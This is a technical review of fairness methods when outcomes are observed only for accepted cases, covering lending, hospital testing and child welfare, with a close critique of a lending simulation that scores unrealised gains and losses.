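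The argument may seem circular, since it assumes that the true outcomes are fair and then finds that making a model fairer brings it closer to them. Wick and colleagues respond that fairness alone does not guarantee accuracy, because a model that guesses at random is also fair. Their experiments show only that fairness and accuracy can improve together when the assumption roughly holds, leaving practitioners to judge whether it does. According to NeurIPS's 2019 review of *Unlocking Fairness*, the conference accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers found the technical contribution and the experiments lacking.

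Wick and colleagues also proposed training on labelled cases with an added penalty equal to the squared difference between the groups' average predictions on unlabelled cases. They tested this on training data that under-represented members of the disadvantaged group with good outcomes. Two methods that enforced fairness using only the training data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. The new method kept selection rates almost equal and was more accurate than an ordinary model. A lender could try this, because it keeps the applications of people it declines. But the method relies on the same "we're all equal" assumption and does not estimate whether those people would repay.

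*Reweighing*, one of the methods that overcompensated, makes some records count more than others in training. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and views reweighing more favourably, concluding that it corrects selection bias but not label bias. Changing how much a record counts doesn't change its label, so a declined applicant who would have repaid but is listed in the database as a defaulter is still mislabelled.

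Wrong labels may also do more harm than missing ones. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the effects of changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and, separately, of reducing the group's share of the data. Changing the labels made models much worse at recognising the group's true positives and damaged fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share did. Recording a declined applicant as a defaulter when they would have repaid is the same kind of change, so a lender may do better to leave that applicant out of the data.

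In a few cases, researchers can study real labelling errors instead of creating them. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, contains many inconsistent labels, and researchers have corrected the labels for whether a person's mouth is slightly open. Training on the corrected labels improved F1 by about 10%. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a method that achieved part of this improvement using the original labels, by modelling how the errors depended on features such as whether the person was smiling. This test was possible because people could look at the photographs again, whereas a lender cannot find out whether someone it declined last year would have repaid.

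### Estimating the outcomes of untested patients

Hospitals make the same mistake as the lender when they record untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, the error is larger for that group. This problem is called *disparate censorship*. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) cites lower rates of colon cancer screening for black patients and biases in heart examinations for women.

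Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a way to estimate the missing results. It is a form of *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between guessing the missing data and fitting a model to the guesses:

1. Train a risk model on tested patients only.
2. Train another model to predict the probability t̂ that doctors test a patient, given the patient's features and group.
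3. Give every patient a label. Tested patients keep their results, and each untested patient gets the risk model's current estimate, such as 0.3, as a *pseudo-label*.
4. Retrain the risk model on all patients, using these labels and a correction based on t̂.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

For a patient with label Q from step 3, the retraining step chooses the new estimate ŷ to minimise

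L(Q, ŷ) + Q · L(ỹ, ŷt̂),

where L is cross-entropy and ỹ is the hospital's record, which is 0 for anyone untested. The first term keeps the estimate close to the label. The second compares the hospital's record with ŷt̂, the probability that the patient is ill and gets a test. For untested patients it lowers the estimate, and it does so more where testing is common. Starting from a pseudo-label of 50%, the best new estimate is about 35% if doctors test 90% of similar patients, but 49% if they test only 10%. Patients from a group that doctors rarely test therefore move up the ranking relative to similar patients from other groups.

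The method is more useful for ranking people than for estimating probabilities. Under Chang and Wiens's assumptions, a model trained only on tested patients would learn the right probabilities given enough data, so the correction probably makes some estimates too low. A hospital with a fixed number of tests needs only a ranking, but a lender that breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment would have to readjust the estimates before using them.

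Chang and Wiens evaluated how well their method ranks patients. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. They measured unfairness with the *ROC gap*. At the same false-alarm rate, a model may detect a larger share of ill patients in one group than in another, and the ROC gap averages this difference over all false-alarm rates.

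The first experiments used 60,000 simulated people, a third of them for training, and varied how illness depended on the recorded features. In the main comparison, a quarter of people got a test, and the group with half the rate of illness was twice as likely to get one. The new method had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that treated untested people as healthy. Training only on tested people gave a higher median of 0.815 but was less reliable. Its lowest AUC was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method, and its largest ROC gap was 0.083, compared with 0.060. Among models with AUCs between 0.825 and 0.875, the average gap was 0.028 for the new method and 0.050 for training on tested people. Among the most accurate models, the two approaches had similar gaps.

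The other test used hospital records of 5,301 black and white patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 90% of these patients had had the relevant blood test, so Chang and Wiens treated the recorded diagnoses as true and used simulated testing rules to hide many of them. Their method's median AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses and above the 0.593 of the best rival. But its median ROC gap was 0.105, and three rivals had smaller gaps, including one of 0.070. Many methods, including theirs, had smaller gaps than the model trained on all the diagnoses, so recovering every missing outcome would not necessarily have given the fairest model.

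Because the experimenters hid the outcomes themselves, these scores measure how well the method recovered them. This is good evidence that estimating missing outcomes can be both more accurate and fairer than recording them as negative. The evidence that it beats dropping the missing cases is more mixed. In both tests, the hiding rules also depended only on patients' recorded features, their group and chance, whereas real doctors respond to things that no database contains.

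### When tested patients mislead the model

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows what can happen when doctors use such information. It studies models meant to detect signs of a heart attack or a related emergency in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some of these emergencies show up clearly on an ECG, but others may not show up at all. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test, which they give only to some patients.

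In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 1,000 have abnormal ones. In each group, 100 patients have a disease that the ECG cannot detect. Another 200 patients in the abnormal group have a disease that it can detect. Doctors test 90% of the patients with abnormal ECGs. Among those with normal ECGs, they test only patients with worrying symptoms, who are 90 of the 100 with hidden disease and 90 of the 900 healthy ones.

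| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 10% | 30% |
| Patients tested | 180 | 900 |
| Disease among tested patients | 50% | 30% |
| Disease among untested patients | 1% | 30% |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG is a danger sign. It would be right about tested patients, but the pattern is reversed among untested patients. Neither more data nor inverse propensity weighting would help, because tested and untested patients with the same ECG have different rates of disease.

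The researchers found signs of this in records from an American emergency department. They trained three large ECG models on patients who had the invasive test, to predict who would then need a stent or bypass surgery. The AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients. Nobody knows which untested patients had the disease, so the researchers checked whether the models could predict which of them would die or have another serious cardiac event within 30 days. Those AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

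These outcomes were missing in reality, and 30-day events are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis because some missed cases cause no event and some events have other causes. But a second experiment supports the explanation. The researchers trained models on 19,955 ECGs from a Chinese hospital, each to predict a different type of heart disease, and evaluated them on the American patients who had not been tested. Models trained on types that are clearly visible on an ECG had AUCs between 0.680 and 0.709. The model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, had an AUC of 0.310.

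A lender could make the same mistake. If loan officers lend to people with short credit histories only when an interview goes very well, the few who get loans may repay at a high rate. A model trained without the interview notes would rate short histories as low-risk and predict repayment for many declined applicants who would default. Chang and Wiens's method begins with a model trained on people with known outcomes, so its first pseudo-labels would contain this error. Filling in unrealised outcomes could then increase lending to people with short histories but leave many of them with debts they cannot repay.

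### When the decision changes the outcome

In child welfare, the decision may affect the outcome a model is used to predict. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation, which may prevent further harm. If it does, the family looks low-risk in the records because the system helped it. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, compare a standard model, which predicts outcomes under past decisions, with one that predicts what would happen without an investigation.

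They trained the second model on calls that workers had not investigated, and evaluated both models with a *doubly robust* estimate. This starts with the second model's prediction for every call, then corrects it using the errors on calls that were not investigated, weighted by inverse propensity. Suppose 1,000 similar families each have a 40% chance of not being investigated, and the model predicts that 30% would have another report without an investigation. Workers do not investigate 400 families, and 160 of them (40%) have another report. The prediction was 10 points too low for these 400 families, and each represents 2.5 families, so the estimate for all 1,000 rises to 40%. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the risk model or the model of past decisions is right.

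Coston and colleagues first simulated 100,000 cases in which they knew both potential outcomes. The standard evaluation, which uses only the outcome that occurred, wrongly scored the standard model higher. The doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth and scored the other model higher.

The next experiment used more than 30,000 calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with another report within six months as the outcome. Nobody can observe what would have happened to investigated families without an investigation. The new model again did better in the doubly robust evaluation, but for investigated families that evaluation relies partly on the model's own predictions. It also assumes selection on observables, which nobody can test.

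A more independent check used the children whom the authorities later placed outside their homes. If each model flagged half of all calls, about the share that workers investigated, the new model would flag 73% of the calls about these children and the standard model about half. Their AUCs for predicting placement were 0.62 and 0.48. This is good evidence that the standard model missed serious cases, although placement is a decision by officials and is known only for investigated families.

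Coston and colleagues also found that adjusting a model to satisfy a standard measure of fairness can make decisions less fair. They illustrate the problem with a school where everyone who gets a tutor passes an exam, but tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor. Some of the boys it flags get tutoring and pass, so the model seems to raise false alarms only about boys, and correcting this apparent bias would make its predictions worse.

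One experiment tested a common correction on simulated data in which one group had a 71% chance of getting help and the other had a 40% chance. The table shows the false-negative error, which is 1 minus the average risk score among people with the bad outcome.

| | Group helped more often | Group helped less often |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes, before correction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Outcomes without help, before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
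| Observed outcomes, after correction | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Outcomes without help, after correction | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The original scores treated the groups equally on the outcomes that mattered. The correction closed a small gap in observed outcomes, opened a larger one in outcomes without help, and increased the error for both groups. It did the most harm to the group that already got less help. The researchers could measure this because they simulated both outcomes. They did not repeat the test on the child-welfare data, where the error rates were already balanced by race. They proved that equal observed error rates imply equal counterfactual ones only under a balance condition, which is unlikely to hold if past decisions favoured one group or helped one group more.

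A decision-maker could also exploit this weakness. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, imagine defendants who will reoffend only if they go to prison. Suppose two groups each contain 60 people who will never reoffend and 40 of these "backlash" defendants. A judge releases everyone in the first group. In the second, the judge releases the 60 but imprisons the 40 backlash defendants, who then reoffend. Equality of opportunity compares release rates among people who did not reoffend. That rate is 100% in both groups, because the measure leaves out the 40 prisoners once they reoffend.

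Blandin and Kash would instead count a person as qualified if some available decision would have been good enough for both the person and the decision-maker. All 100 people in each group then qualify, and the release rates are 100% and 60%. This closes the loophole in principle, but the argument is conceptual and includes no data on how often the problem arises. An auditor would still have to estimate how the 40 prisoners would have behaved if released, because those outcomes are missing.

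### Learning fair decisions from past ones

The studies so far train a model to predict outcomes and leave the decision to someone else. *Off-policy learning*, such as Swaminathan and Joachims' method, searches directly for a better decision rule. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) adds fairness requirements to this search. *Action fairness*, its version of demographic parity, requires decisions to be independent of group. To achieve this, a neural network condenses each person's features into a summary that helps to predict outcomes but does not reveal the person's group. The method then looks for the rule that gives the best average outcome using only this summary. It can also penalise differences between the groups' average outcomes, or maximise the average outcome of the worse-off group.

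The test used 3,000 simulated loan applicants, for whom the outcome of either decision was known. The table shows the average outcomes for one version of the method.

| Policy | Overall | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without fairness | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Action fairness | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| Action fairness, penalising the gap | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Action fairness, helping the worse-off group | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

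Every fairness requirement lowered the overall result, and none made group 0 better off. Action fairness removed almost all of group 0's benefit and hardly affected group 1. This is probably because group 1 makes up about 70% of the applicants, so a rule that cannot distinguish the groups gets the best overall result by suiting group 1. The last policy closed the gap by halving group 1's outcome.

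Frauen and colleagues also used data from the Oregon health insurance experiment, which offered free insurance to low-income adults in 2008. They wanted a policy that chose whom to insure so as to reduce people's medical costs, without discriminating by gender. Action fairness cut the correlation between gender and the policy's decisions from 0.129 to 0.015, while the policy's estimated value fell only slightly, from 0.137 to 0.130. Both values are estimates because the data don't include people's outcomes under the opposite decision.

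Equal decisions can still produce unequal results, so Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, also consider *outcome fairness*, which requires people with the same recorded features to have the same expected outcome in each group. They prove that a policy can achieve both equal decisions and outcome fairness only if neither group does better under both decisions. Suppose 70% of men and 60% of women find work after a training course, compared with 40% of men and 45% of women without it. Randomly admitting one-third of each group would give both a 50% employment rate. If men did better both with and without the course, no policy that treated the groups alike could equalise the results.

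The condition always holds when a declined applicant's outcome counts as zero, because refusal then gives both groups the same outcome. But if similar applicants from the two groups would benefit differently from a loan, only refusing them all satisfies both requirements. Counting what happens to people after a refusal could therefore change which policies are fair, though it does not change which one earns a lender the most.

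When no policy is fair in both senses, Bian and colleagues find the policies that cannot gain one kind of fairness without losing some of the other, then choose the most valuable of them. They apply this method to Belgian motor insurance and an entrepreneurship training programme, and report more fairness of both kinds with a modest loss of revenue. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) limits the gap between groups' average rewards, using a doubly robust estimate of that gap. It reports smaller gaps and competitive overall performance on simulated and real data.

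When such methods use real records and fairness depends on outcomes, they must estimate a policy's fairness as well as its value. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) first estimates how each person would fare under each decision, then transforms the features that the policy can use. The fairness requirement can therefore be changed without estimating the outcomes again. But if past decisions depended on unrecorded factors that also affect outcomes, the estimate of the policy's value may be wrong.

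## A lending simulation that optimises unrealised gains and losses over time

The supervised experiments all start from a fixed set of records, but a real lender's records grow with every loan, and a group it turns away this quarter will be missing from the data it learns from next quarter. Lee and colleagues simulated this process over several quarters and compared five ways of choosing borrowers, one of which counts unrealised gains and losses. The simulation is their evidence that counting these gains and losses can improve both performance and fairness when decisions are repeated.

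Lee and colleagues first sort the uncertainty in automated decisions into six kinds. Three of these arise when a lender does not know which existing inequalities it ought to correct, whether its data represent the people who apply, or whether its features measure what it cares about. They say that an organisation should deal with these problems at their source, for example by consulting the people affected or collecting more data. The simulation is about the other three. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether a different rule would do better. *Prediction uncertainty* is the range of plausible repayment probabilities for one applicant, which tends to be wider for groups with few past borrowers. *Feedback uncertainty* comes from never seeing whether declined applicants would have repaid.

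### The simulated applicants

The applicants come from a data generator that Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Bias on Demand*. Each of the 20,000 applicants belongs to one of two groups and has a salary, a city zone and a hidden score. A higher salary raises the score, some zones lower it, and the generator adds random noise. Applicants who score above a cut-off would repay. Because the researchers create everyone's outcome, they can check decisions about people the simulated lender declined. They can also add several kinds of bias against one group.

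| Bias | What it changes for the affected group |
|---|---|
| Historical bias on repayment | They really do repay less often than others with the same salary and zone |
| Measurement bias on repayment | They repay as often as others, but the records show fewer repayments |
| Historical bias on salary or zone | They really do earn less or live in worse zones |
| Proxy measurement bias | The records understate their salaries |
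| Interaction bias | High earners among them really do repay less often |

Repayment records can contain measurement bias, even though a bank presumably knows whether it got its money back. Baumann and colleagues give the example of bank clerks who are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. A man and a woman who both pay two weeks late are equally creditworthy, but only the woman's record shows a missed payment.

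The biases can be severe. At its highest setting, historical bias on repayment lowers the hidden score by 4, twice the standard deviation of the score's random noise.

Lee and colleagues divide the applicants into successive quarters. In the first quarter, the lender sees every applicant's outcome and uses these outcomes to train a *logistic regression*, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. In every later quarter, the lender decides whom to accept, sees outcomes only for the loans it granted, and updates the model.

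The lender also has a budget equal to 80% of the number of applicants who would repay. If 2,500 people apply in a quarter and half of them would repay, the lender can make 1,000 loans. A real lender could not set a budget this way, because it does not know how many applicants would repay.

The budget probably matters much more than the minimum predicted repayment probability for a loan, which is only 10%. A repaid loan earns 40% of its value. If a default loses the whole loan, the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 71%. A 10% minimum would make sense only if a default lost less than about 4.5% of the loan.

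### Five ways to choose borrowers

The *naive* method lends according to the current model and never explores. Three other methods use the same kind of model but reserve some loans for applicants in an uncertain region between clear acceptance and clear rejection. This division follows a proposal by Kilbertus and colleagues. Depending on the settings, 60% to 80% of the budget goes to the clear cases.

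*Random exploration* gives each applicant in the uncertain region the same small chance of a loan, whatever the model predicts.

*Probability-weighted exploration* also samples from the uncertain region, but favours applicants with higher predicted probabilities of repaying. This makes exploration cheaper. Suppose half of the uncertain applicants have a 70% chance of repaying and half have a 30% chance. On average, 50% of applicants chosen at random would repay, compared with 58% of those chosen with probability weighting. If each repaid loan gains 0.4 and each default loses 1, the average loss per exploratory loan falls from 0.30 to 0.19.

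*Uncertainty-aware exploration* samples at random from applicants whose 95% confidence interval includes the cut-off. The interval is wide when the lender has seen few similar people. If a model used only group membership and half of each group's known borrowers had repaid, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for a group with 400 borrowers and 20 points for a group with 25. With a cut-off of 60%, only applicants from the smaller group would qualify for exploration.

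These methods are simpler than the theory in the same paper. Lee and colleagues propose estimating repayment from an experiment in which the lender grants some loans without regard to applicants' features, but in the simulation the model learns from all granted loans. They also suggest favouring an uncertain applicant in proportion to the chance that this person is the better risk, a comparison the simulated methods do not make. For example, if one applicant's estimated chance of repayment is 70% with a standard error of 5 points and another's is 60% with a standard error of 10, the second applicant has about a 19% chance of being the better risk.

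The fifth method, *counterfactual utility maximisation*, has no separate exploration. It trains the logistic regression on a different objective, which includes a term for applicants who do not get a loan.

### What the training objective does

For each applicant, let p be the model's predicted probability of repayment and Y the outcome. The method replaces the yes-or-no decision with a *soft decision*,

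D = σ(α(p − τ)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, τ is the cut-off and α controls how sharply D rises around it. With α = 20 and τ = 0.6, predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give soft decisions of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. The lender resets τ each quarter to fit its budget. Training then looks for the model that maximises the sum over applicants of

D(Yg − (1 − Y)l) + (1 − D)(pg − (1 − p)l).

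The first part is the realised profit on a granted loan. The second part is meant to cover unrealised gains and losses, with the prediction p standing in for the unknown outcome. The whole expression simplifies to

(g + l)[p + D(Y − p)] − l.

When D = 1, this equals the profit on the loan. When D = 0, it equals (g + l)p − l, the profit the lender would expect from the loan it did not make. Declining an applicant who seems likely to repay therefore scores as highly as lending to them.

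This is not the utility that Lee and colleagues define earlier in their paper, which treats declining a repayer as a loss. It is also the opposite of two-sided profit, which subtracts the missed gain. With g = 0.4 and l = 1, the scores for declining an applicant are:

| Score | 90% chance of repaying | 20% chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Realised profit | 0 | 0 |
| Two-sided profit | −0.26 | +0.72 |
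| Utility defined earlier in the paper | −0.86 | +0.12 |
| Training objective | +0.26 | −0.72 |

If the predictions are right on average, the training objective has the same expected value whichever decision the lender makes. Its influence comes from how it changes the predictions. Training moves each prediction in the direction that increases the objective, with a strength given by the derivative with respect to p:

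(g + l)(1 − D)[1 + αD(Y − p)].

The next table shows this derivative as a multiple of g + l, again with α = 20 and τ = 0.6. Positive numbers mean that training pushes the prediction up.

| Predicted probability | If the applicant repays | If the applicant defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.01 | +1.00 |
| 40% | +1.19 | +0.84 |
| 60% | +2.50 | −2.50 |
| 80% | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| 95% | 0.00 | −0.02 |

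Whether an applicant repays or defaults makes a large difference to how training changes the predictions only for applicants near the cut-off. Training hardly changes predictions well above the cut-off, and it raises those well below it by almost the same amount for repayers and defaulters.

This resembles the optimism in some bandit methods, which rate unfamiliar options highly so that the learner tries them. But those methods become less optimistic as evidence accumulates. Here the push depends on how low the prediction is, so it applies equally to people from a group the lender has never served and people from a group with a long record of defaults.

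Changing the formula to match the paper's earlier definition would push predictions for declined applicants in the opposite direction. Their term would become (1 − D)((1 − p)g − pl), which grows as p falls, so training could improve the score by lowering predictions for people the lender was already declining. Two-sided profit would have the same problem. Neither version of the formula contains any new information about these people. When a model's own predictions stand in for missing outcomes, the sign of one term can determine whether training makes the lender more open to people it has excluded or more confident in excluding them.

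Lee and colleagues do not discuss this property of their formula, and their software might work differently. The upward push would disappear, for example, if the software treated p in the term for declined applicants as a fixed number during each update. Their paper links to the code for the data generator, *BiasOnDemand*, but Baumann and colleagues' documentation for it covers only how to create the data, not the five lending methods.

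The formula also requires a value of Y for people the lender declined. With the settings above, an applicant with a prediction of 55% falls below the cut-off but has D = 0.27, so their outcome still affects training. The paper does not explain which value the method uses when the lender never saw that outcome. Recording these applicants as defaulters, or using outcomes available only in a simulation, could have a large effect near the cut-off.

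When a lender has a fixed budget, raising predictions changes who gets a loan only if it changes how applicants rank. Suppose a model had all the outcomes and could fit each kind of applicant separately. With α = 20 and τ = 0.6, the objective would be highest if the model predicted 53% for applicants with a true repayment rate of 30%, 60% for those at 50%, and 85% for those at 80%. These predictions are too high but put the applicants in the right order, so the lender would choose the same people as it would with accurate predictions. Any change in who gets loans must therefore come from missing outcomes or from the limits of the model and its training. A logistic regression, for example, has only a few weights, so it cannot adjust each prediction separately. If many people below the cut-off belong to one group, the easiest way to raise their predictions may be to raise the weight on that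 group.

### Results when repayment records are biased

In the main comparison, with moderate historical and measurement bias on repayment, counterfactual utility maximisation reduced the gaps between the groups much more than the other methods did, without lowering cumulative profit. With no bias, all five methods performed similarly.

Lee and colleagues then varied measurement bias on repayment and set the other biases to zero. As this bias grew, counterfactual utility maximisation earned higher profit and had much smaller gaps than the other four methods, which gave similar results. It was less profitable when there was no bias, but this disadvantage disappeared at low levels of bias. The differences in profit were modest. The chart's profit scale runs only from 6 to 7, so no method earned over about 17% more than another.

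These results fit Wick and colleagues' finding that fairness and accuracy can improve together when the records are biased but the true outcomes are unrelated to group membership. A lender that trusts such records turns away good customers from the affected group.

It also makes sense that exploration did not help much, because lending to more people from the affected group produces more records with the same bias. If clerks are stricter with women and so consistently record them as repaying late, a thousand more loans to women would make the lender's estimate more precise but no less biased. Confidence intervals do not reveal this bias, because they reflect how much data the lender has, not whether the data are accurate.

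The paper calculates its fairness measures from true rather than recorded repayment, which is the right choice for this question. It does not specify which it uses for profit. This matters under measurement bias, because a loan that was repaid can be recorded as unpaid, or the reverse.

### Results for other kinds of bias

An appendix tests many more combinations of settings, and its results are much less favourable to counterfactual utility maximisation.

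| Bias | Counterfactual utility maximisation | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias on repayment | Selection-rate gap shrinks towards zero | The naive method has the smallest gap in accuracy |
| Measurement bias on repayment | Selection-rate gap shrinks towards zero, and the gap in accuracy almost disappears | Larger gaps in accuracy |
| Proxy measurement bias | Worst of the five on fairness, with a selection-rate gap that grows over time | Probability-weighted exploration has the smallest false-positive gap |
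| Interaction bias | Large gaps | Large gaps for every method |

Probability-weighted exploration was the most profitable method in nearly every condition, and counterfactual utility maximisation was "consistently the least profitable". Lee and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between fairness and profit. The naive method was not the most profitable either, which they attribute to its lack of data on the minority.

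This is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where counterfactual utility maximisation became more profitable than the other methods as measurement bias grew, because the appendix also covers that kind of bias. The two analyses may have used different settings, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The claim that the method costs little or no profit therefore depends on which results one relies on.

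Across all conditions, the selection-rate gaps for counterfactual utility maximisation form two clusters, one near zero under bias in the repayment labels and another much higher under proxy bias. The method also has the widest spread of false-negative gaps, so its treatment of applicants who would have repaid is the least predictable. Probability-weighted exploration has the most consistent false-positive gaps, the highest median profit and the narrowest spread of profit. Like uncertainty-aware exploration, it usually has smaller selection-rate gaps than the naive method.

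If a lender had to pick one of the five methods without knowing what was wrong with its data, these results would favour probability-weighted exploration. This method learns about uncertain applicants by lending to some of them, and does not score unrealised gains and losses.

Lee and colleagues describe the simulations as illustrations of how uncertainty can cause unfairness, not as tests of systems ready for use, and they offer no guarantee of fairness. They say that they cannot generalise about how well counterfactual utility maximisation works across scenarios, and that no method is best in every case. They leave real-world tests to future work. Their conclusion about performance and fairness is therefore best read as a claim that both sometimes improve. The main comparison supports that claim if its profit figures reflect true repayment.

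### Why the kind of bias might matter

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results under proxy bias to errors in the proxy that carry over into the method's utility estimates. The method uses a predicted repayment probability in place of the missing outcome, and that prediction will be too low if the records understate someone's salary.

An experiment by Baumann and colleagues suggests a further reason. They trained ordinary models with and without information about group membership. When recorded repayment was biased but the features were accurate, removing group membership solved the problem, because the model could no longer learn the false pattern that one group repays less often. When a feature was biased, removing group membership made decisions less fair, because the model could no longer use it to learn to correct the feature.

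Suppose an employer records salaries of 25,000 for women who earn 30,000. A model that uses applicants' gender can learn from past loans that these women repay as often as men with recorded salaries of 30,000, and raise their scores accordingly. Without gender as an input, the model would treat them like men who earn 25,000.

The training objective for counterfactual utility maximisation makes little use of outcomes far from the cut-off. This could help when repayment records are biased, because the model learns less of the false difference between groups, but it could do harm when salaries are biased, because the model learns less of the correction it needs. The objective also pushes low predictions upward, which may add to the benefit under biased repayment records, since the affected group has more people below the cut-off.

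Nobody has tested this explanation. It also assumes that the logistic regression uses group membership. Lee and colleagues list group membership among the data the lender observes but do not confirm that the model uses it. Their results suggest that it does. When measurement bias on repayment is the only bias, salary and zone do not differ between the groups, so a model without group membership would have little basis for treating the groups differently.

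Lee and colleagues present their five methods as a series of comparisons that each isolate one mechanism, but counterfactual utility maximisation differs from the naive method in both adding unrealised outcomes and training on profit rather than predictive accuracy. The improvement under biased repayment records could come from either change. Lee and colleagues could have tested this fairly easily by training the same logistic regression on only the realised-profit part of the objective, D(Yg − (1 − Y)l), without the term for declined applicants.

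All five methods may fail under interaction bias for a different reason. This generator setting makes high earners in one group less likely to repay. An ordinary logistic regression without an interaction term gives salary the same weight in both groups, so it cannot represent a difference that grows with salary, even with more exploration.

A lender would struggle to choose a method from these results, because it would need to know which kind of bias its data had. Baumann and colleagues point out that historical and measurement bias can look very similar in the data. If women's recorded repayment rate is 10 percentage points below men's, the records alone do not show whether women defaulted more often or clerks were stricter with them. The lender would need outside evidence, such as an audit of how clerks apply deadlines.

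### How closely the simulation resembles lending

In the first quarter, the simulated lender has an outcome for every applicant, which real lenders almost never have. To get this, a real lender would have to approve everyone for three months. If half of 2,500 applicants repaid, and each repaid loan gained 0.4 while each default lost 1, the lender would lose 750 in total. A perfect lender with a budget of 1,000 loans would earn 400 a quarter, so it would need almost two quarters to recover that loss.

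Having every outcome from the first quarter also makes the later missing outcomes less important. A logistic regression with a few weights can learn a lot from 2,500 unselected cases, and that many outcomes give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points on the overall repayment rate. This may be another reason exploration made little difference in the main comparison. A better test of learning from selective feedback would start with records from a lender that had excluded most of one group.

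Lee and colleagues are concerned above all with groups that have too little data, but their list of varied settings does not include under-representation. According to Baumann and colleagues' documentation, the generator can create it, either by removing a share of the disadvantaged group or by removing people selectively based on a feature such as salary. Without these options, the simulation mainly tests what happens when data are wrong or groups really differ, and much less what happens when people from a group are missing from the data.

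Selection is also simpler than in a real bank, because the simulated lender decides using only recorded features and chance. Selection on observables therefore holds, and the simulation cannot produce the kind of failure that Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer studied in heart tests, where doctors act on information missing from the model's data.

The paper is inconsistent about which group is disadvantaged. Its main text describes group 1 as the advantaged majority and group 0 as the disadvantaged minority, but its equations lower the salaries and scores of group 1. The original generator does the same, and there group 1 is the disadvantaged, under-represented group. Lee and colleagues may have swapped the labels before analysing the data, though they do not mention it. If they did not swap them, the bias fell on the group they call the majority, and claims about which group gained would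 be reversed. The size of the gaps would be the same either way.

The number of rounds is also unclear. The main text and charts refer to ten quarters, but the list of settings divides the data into eight. The paper says that the appendix covers 10,935 configurations, but its formula gives 32,805. The smaller number would be right if the researchers varied five kinds of bias, as in their charts, rather than the six they list. These problems would make the results difficult to reproduce without the code, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

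Finally, the simulated applicants never react to the lender. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, point out that each lending decision may change the population that later decisions apply to. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites findings that, when decisions change the population in this way, fairness rules designed for a single round can widen disparities over time.

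A lender that becomes more generous to people with low predicted chances of repayment could help or harm them. Borrowers who repay would build credit records that help them later, but those who default would be worse off than if the lender had refused them, and their group's record would look worse too. A method that raises low predictions without learning who will repay would produce both effects, and the simulation does not count either of them.

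## Other sequential experiments in which only accepted cases reveal outcomes

Lee and colleagues' simulated lender started with an outcome for every applicant, so it never had to make up for data missing because of its own past refusals. Other researchers have simulated lenders and courts that begin with a faulty policy and see outcomes only for the people they accept. In some of these experiments, the decisions also change the people who apply later.

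### How a fixed cut-off can exclude a group for ever

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans every quarter. As before, the lender needs 80% of borrowers to repay. Its first model rates one group 20 points too high and the other 20 points too low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 70% | 90% |
| Lender's first estimate | 90% | 70% |
| First decision | Lend to everyone | Decline everyone |
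| Outcomes the lender sees | 700 repayments, 300 defaults | None |
| Next estimate | 70% | 70% |
| Cost of the mistake | 50,000, once | 50,000 every quarter |

The lender corrects its overestimate of group A after one quarter of losses, but it never corrects its underestimate of group B, because declining those applicants produces no evidence that the estimate is wrong. If it instead accepted 5% of the applicants it would normally decline, it would make 50 loans a quarter to group B. After a year it would have about 180 repayments from 200 loans, enough to show that the group is profitable. The same policy would lose about 2,500 a quarter on group A.

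Kilbertus and colleagues prove two results about this trap for *deterministic* policies, which always make the same decision about applicants with the same features. The first applies when a policy rejects every applicant of some kind that is worth accepting. The data it collects then include no applicants of that kind, so how a new policy treats them doesn't affect its score on those data. At least one of the top-scoring policies will therefore keep rejecting them, and will perform worse in reality than the best policy.

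The second result covers a lender that updates its policy repeatedly. An update is *non-exploring* if it never accepts anyone whom the previous policy would have declined. If the first policy is too strict, and update t has at most a probability δₜ of accepting anyone new, the chance that the lender has found the best policy after many updates is at most the sum of the δₜ. With ten updates and a 1% chance each time, that chance is at most 10%, so the lender will probably still be too strict. Some learning algorithms change their decisions only when they make mistakes on the training data, and they make few mistakes on a very strict lender's data because almost everyone it accepts repays.

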